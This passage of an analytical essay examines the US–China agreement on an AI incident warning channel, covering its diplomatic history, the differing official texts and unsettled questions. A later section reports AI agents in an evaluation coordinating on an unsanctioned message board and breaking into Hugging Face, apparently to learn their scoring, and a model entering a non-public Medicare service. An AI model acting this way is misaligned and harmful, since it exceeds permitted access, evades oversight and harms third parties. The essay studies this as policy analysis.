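A small country with few diplomatic contacts stands to gain most from a directory, but it may have only a few officials to answer calls. Vanuatu raised this problem in the same debate, recorded in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*. The same officials have to staff the UN directory, regional networks and a separate round-the-clock network for cybercrime. Tonga's representative said existing relationships with partners brought help quickly after an attack on its health system in 2025. Argentina argued that regular tests would not suffice unless governments trusted the directory enough to use it in an emergency.

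Dominioni reports that several governments, including China and the United States, were cautious about proposals to give private companies and other outside organizations specific roles, such as having their own contacts in the directory. As a result, a firm that discovers an intrusion still has to persuade its own government to contact the other government.

No government has publicly said that it used any of these channels over the AI-assisted intrusions of 2026. Any use could have gone unreported, because the UN directory does not store messages and the OSCE's staff do not track how members use its channel. The 2016 warning became public only after the election, when the White House confirmed it.

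## The US–China channel for AI incidents, 2023 to 2026

On September 25 and 26, 2026, the United States and China announced that they would set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The two governments have told the public almost nothing about how it will work, so it may be quite different from the Cold War hotline that commentators quickly compared it to.

### Human control and the first proposals

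In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Their statement covered only the final decision. Either military could still use AI to interpret radar data, recommend targets or run the networks that carry orders, and any of these uses can mislead the person who makes that decision.

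Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February 2026 that the United States and China had found an important point of agreement, even as both showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into their nuclear systems. *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, includes her view and two sets of proposals for addressing dangers that the 2024 statement left out. The proposals come from members of a dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

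Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command networks or important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under an intruder's control. The target country might be unable to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack.

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. Jiang worried that one country's automated defenses might respond to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. Over a hotline, a government could explain that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. In the first hours, "still under investigation" is probably the explanation officials could most often give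 honestly.

Jiang also asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control," so that the two governments could not use the same phrase for very different levels of machine autonomy.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

President Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026, and the two governments agreed to talk about safety protocols for AI, according to a Wall Street Journal report in the Greek newspaper To Vima. Fudan University (2026) credited the visit with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries. Stanford's DigiChina was more cautious, writing of the "uncertain promise" of the newly announced channels in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*.

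The subject became more urgent that summer. Al-Sayed recounts a steady run of news from July on about advanced AI models breaching other organizations' computer systems. Reuters reported on September 4 that the two governments were preparing to hold talks on AI safety in the middle of the month. They would be the first formal talks on AI in Trump's second term, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side.

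Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng on the weekend of September 19 and 20 at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. American officials proposed a dialogue through which the two governments would notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Bessent said the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

Chinese officials were slower to confirm this. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that AI had come up during the trade consultations. On September 24 a New York Times reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether Beijing had agreed to an emergency line. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, referred the reporter to China's earlier statement on the trade talks and to the responsible authorities, according to Yicai's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026).

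Trump and Xi met at the White House the same day. In Xinhua's account of their talks, Xi said the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse, and Trump said that AI concerned the future of humanity. The account does not mention a channel. The White House published the announcement late on Friday, September 25, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs followed on Saturday with a list of results, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

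#### The two texts

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American wording beside the version that China's State Council published. The two versions differ in small ways but are similar enough that negotiators probably worked from one draft.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
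| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for artificial intelligence. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text keeps "artificial intelligence". The difference is harmless if the two terms mean the same thing, but many researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and hardly any incident so far would qualify under that definition. Bessent seems to use the term broadly, to mean AI in general, though a written definition would remove the doubt.

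Neither government promised to slow its own AI development. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

#### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On November 10 Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems." He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control. He also repeated that they would set up a direct channel for serious incidents. China's public summary of the agreement did not list model testing or human control as topics (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

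Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, for about an hour. According to Xinhua, Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump suggested cooperating on agriculture, energy and "super intelligence." Xinhua's account doesn't mention the incident channel or the AI dialogue.

The next day Bessent said both leaders had also reached an understanding on military AI that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Xinhua reported only Xi's general remark about human control, with no reference to military operations. Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither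 side had explained, more than a week after the meeting, how the understanding would work.

#### Whether the November dialogue took place

There is no public sign that the promised dialogue met in November as a separate session. Beijing Daily reported that at a briefing on October 8, the Chinese foreign ministry declined to say when the dialogue would meet or whether senior officials would attend, and again referred the question to the responsible authorities. On November 17, EconoTimes reported that the governments still had not announced a date. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may count the leaders' conversation there as the promised exchange. Officials may also have met without announcing it.

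The lack of an announcement matters because the negotiators had left the details for November. A person involved on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, that they did so because time had been very short in September. Yuyuan Tantian is a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, so its article is a fair guide to what Beijing was willing to make public.

### What the two governments have not settled

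The first open question is what counts as a reportable incident. Yuyuan Tantian wanted the two sides to agree on categories and grades of AI risk, and on what a model would have to do for them to call it a serious loss of control. Agreement may be hard because the governments worry about different things. Lonergan points out that China sees AI risks partly as threats to the Communist Party's rule, and Yuyuan Tantian's list of dangers includes deepfakes that damage public trust. American officials probably would not use an emergency channel for a fake video of a politician. Washington and Moscow had a similar disagreement over cyber incidents in 2013, when the Russians wanted to include what people publish online.

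The phrase "involving its models" is another difficulty. EconoTimes reports Bessent as saying that each government should be able to notify the other about a serious incident involving its own models. This is simple if a company is running its own model. But Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download, and Bessent complained in November that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese ones. If a criminal in a third country uses a Chinese model to attack a hospital, Beijing may not know about it or may see no reason to report it.

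Nobody has announced who would staff the channel, and proposals for where to house it differ widely. Jiang wanted a line between militaries. Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, called in October for a secure channel modeled on the Washington–Moscow hotline. Al-Sayed discusses an office like the risk reduction centers.

So far trade negotiators have done most of the visible work. Their involvement could help, since a channel outside the military might avoid the routing that has left American calls to the Chinese armed forces unanswered. But it could also tie the channel to disputes about tariffs and chips. The Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the trade truce lasts only until January 10, 2027, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen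 even as trade, tech disputes linger*. China has often suspended military channels during disputes, and could suspend this one too.

Bessent spoke of swift notification, but neither government has published a deadline or described what the receiving side should do. Yuyuan Tantian asked how the two governments should deal with a failure to report, the only public sign that anyone on the Chinese side is thinking about enforcement.

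### What the channel could be good for

Lonergan argues that people should judge the arrangement as a confidence-building measure. It is not arms control, because it would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between them, and it has no means of verification or enforcement.

This is a fair standard, since the 1963 hotline did not remove any missiles and nobody considers it a failure for that reason. But a confidence-building measure works only when a government wants its rival to understand what it is doing. Lonergan describes the US and China as fearing some uses of AI while competing to lead in it, and she quotes Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins." Each government may want the other to understand an accident but still want to keep the model that caused it secret.

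#### What a government can see

Al-Sayed objects that governments may lack the information an AI channel would need to carry. A message between risk reduction centers usually describes something the sending government did, such as launching its own missile. But private companies develop the most advanced American AI, and Washington regulates them lightly and encourages them to volunteer models for testing. Some of the year's break-ins came to light only because the companies reported them. She therefore thinks an AI channel modeled on the centers would be pointless unless governments also regulate the companies and hold them accountable.

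"Pointless" is too strong, because even an ill-informed government can acknowledge a foreign complaint, promise to investigate, say that it did not order an attack, and pass on what companies choose to tell it. But she is right that officials could share only what they knew, and a better link between the capitals would not change that. The one benefit she sees in fixed message formats is that writing them would force both governments to think through technical and organizational questions they have so far avoided.

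Al-Sayed warns that treating an incident as a matter between states can also draw attention away from the developer whose safeguards failed. If two governments settled an incident quietly, the public might never learn which company had caused it.

Cantwell's proposal would partly address this problem. Her crisis channel is part of a six-point framework, summarized in IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026). The framework also calls for mandatory safety standards, independent audits before release, reporting of serious failures and protection for employees who raise concerns. With these measures, Washington would have more to report to Beijing. The framework is only a proposal, and she released it two weeks after the governments had agreed on a channel. It would add domestic reporting, which the September agreement lacks. California state senator Jerry McNerney told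 Yuyuan Tantian that federal progress might be slow and that his state could try out arrangements first. A state could require companies to report incidents, but it would still have to rely on Washington to warn Beijing.

#### Criteria or habit

According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning and a common understanding of how to respond to one, so one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an article from the Institute for Security and Technology, instead emphasizes that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking."

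LaRoche's position implies that negotiators should write definitions before they rely on the channel, while the institute's implies that officials should start exchanging messages soon, so that the first serious warning comes from someone they already know.

The American cyber warning of October 2016 supports the institute's argument, because the Russians had no routine cyber messages to compare it with. Regular notifications can also produce criteria. Yuyuan Tantian argued that without notifications there would be no record of cases from which to learn how these risks develop. But LaRoche's point is strongest for the most serious incidents, where officials will have had no practice and may have very little time.

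The channel could start small. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warned that distrust could hinder them. Officials might report small incidents in a short format, test the line every week, and revise the incident categories each year. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the summit's emphasis on working-level contact as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized," according to ABC News.

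### If the Hugging Face agents had entered a Chinese platform

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation.

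Now imagine that the agents had broken into a similar platform in China, and that the AI incident channel was already open.

Security staff at the Chinese platform or engineers at OpenAI would probably notice first. The Chinese staff would see an intrusion from abroad, with little to show that it came from a test. The engineers would know about the test but might not know that the agents had left it. American officials, who would have to send the warning, might know nothing until the company, an intelligence agency or a journalist told them.

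OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the system had belonged to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have had much more reason to suspect espionage than those in Australia, a friendly country.

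#### What Washington could truthfully say

American officials would learn the facts gradually, and an honest message would have to change with them.

| Stage | What officials might be able to say | What they would not yet know |
|---|---|---|
| First hours | An American company's AI test may have reached a Chinese platform, and the company is trying to stop it | How many agents took part, and what else they entered |
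| Next day or two | The company has shut down the agents it found, and here are the times and network addresses | Whether it found them all |
| Weeks later | How many agents joined, how they coordinated and what they seemed to want | Exactly why they did it |

Officials using the channel would be tempted to say too much too early. An official could have sincerely assured Beijing on the first day that the agents were isolated, and METR's report would have shown a few weeks later that this was wrong. Beijing might then have doubted the rest of the message. Johnson took a similar risk with his "sole purpose" message about the USS Liberty in June 1967.

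Sending the message would account for very little of the delay. In an invented example, OpenAI needs three hours to notice the problem and nine more to trace it to China and inform Washington. American officials spend six hours checking and clearing a message, and Chinese staff take another six to get it to someone who can act. The total is 24 hours. A secure line that is ten minutes faster than e-mail would shorten the delay by less than 1 percent. If the company had to call the government within an hour of noticing the problem, and officials could warn Beijing before the tracing was complete, the total would fall to 16 hours.

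#### Why Beijing might believe it

Hundreds of American AI agents broke into a Chinese company's computers, apparently to find out how someone was grading a test. The true explanation, that an experiment had run out of control, would sound like a poor excuse, because a government that had ordered the break-in might well invent the same story.

An early warning would help, especially if it arrived before China complained, as would details that Chinese engineers could compare with their own records. If the Americans listed every computer they knew the agents had entered, including some the Chinese had not found, they would give up access that a spy would want to keep. The Americans could also announce when the traffic would stop. China could easily check this, but it would prove only that someone in the United States could control the agents, which would also be true in a deliberate attack.

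The company's records would be better evidence of intent because they would include its instructions to the agents. But a determined government could forge them, so an outside investigation would be useful. Chinese officials might not trust an American evaluator unless their own specialists could question its staff. Even then, the Americans could be honest about this intrusion while hiding another. The evidence could make the explanation much more likely, but not certain.

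The Chinese side would also need to know what to do with the warning. At a minimum, its duty officers should confirm that it had arrived, preserve the platform's records, and tell military commanders that the intrusion had a possible innocent explanation. If the two sides had not agreed on this beforehand, the warning might do harm, because Chinese leaders who had not known about the intrusion would learn of it from the Americans and might treat the message as a confession.

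### How far the comparison with nuclear lines holds

Private ownership, the most obvious difference between AI warnings and launch notices, matters less than it seems. A government can announce private space launches because the companies need its permission and tell it their plans, and Washington could require AI companies to report too. The harder problem is that runaway agents would surprise the people in charge, so officials could not give notice in advance as they do for a scheduled launch. The closer nuclear precedent is the 1971 agreement on accidents, which relied on the reporting government's judgment.

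A large test of AI agents that can attack computer systems could resemble a missile launch, because the company running it knows the date in advance. A brief notice of the test dates, and of the network addresses the agents would use if they escaped, would help the other country recognize an accident. But the company might object that the notice would help rivals follow its work, and the notice would not help if the agents escaped by another route.

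Speed is a more serious problem than it was with missiles, which take half an hour to arrive. If each of the 700 agents in the July attack had taken one action a minute, they would have taken 42,000 in an hour. Officials could not discuss these with their counterparts as they happened, so the company and the target would have to stop the agents themselves. If two automated defenses began striking each other, as Jiang fears, the channel would probably be too slow to affect the first exchange.

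A warning sent through the channel could influence what people do next, but only if a person can read it and hold back a response. This makes the Shenzhen understanding important for the channel. But neither government has defined a "major military operation," and an automatic counterattack on a computer network might not count as one.

Secrecy gives governments a reason to keep quiet that they seldom have with missile tests. Radar and satellites will detect a long-range missile anyway, so announcing it gives little away. An AI break-in may go unnoticed, and reporting it could reveal what an unreleased model can do. A government comes out ahead by sending a warning when

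*p* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the other side would find out anyway, *L* is the extra harm if it finds out without a warning, and *c* is the cost of what the warning reveals.

| | *p* | *L* | *c* | *p* × *L* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile test | 0.99 | 10 | 0.5 | 9.9 | Warn |
| AI break-in that is hard to detect | 0.2 | 10 | 3 | 2 | Stay silent |
| The same break-in, with better detection | 0.5 | 10 | 3 | 5 | Warn |

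The numbers are invented, but they show what might change a government's decision. Reporting laws and protection for employees who speak up would make discovery more likely. Chan's limited exchanges would reduce what a government loses by giving a warning. *L* is larger when the target might respond with force, so a selfish government should be more willing to report an intrusion into a military network than one into a company's website, provided it learns of the intrusion in time.

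A warning can also reveal a weakness, as a question to Moscow would have done during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. An AI warning could reveal even more. If the agents had found a flaw in widely used software, a full explanation would show the recipient how to break into other systems running it, including those of the sender's own agencies. It might also show the recipient how to defeat a company's safeguards.

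A first message could leave out how the intrusion worked and give only its time, the affected computers and the steps under way to stop it. Engineers could report the flaw to the software's maker so that a patch would be ready before more people learned the details. Chinese officials would have to accept a less complete explanation for a while, even though they would have the most reason to want a full one at that point.
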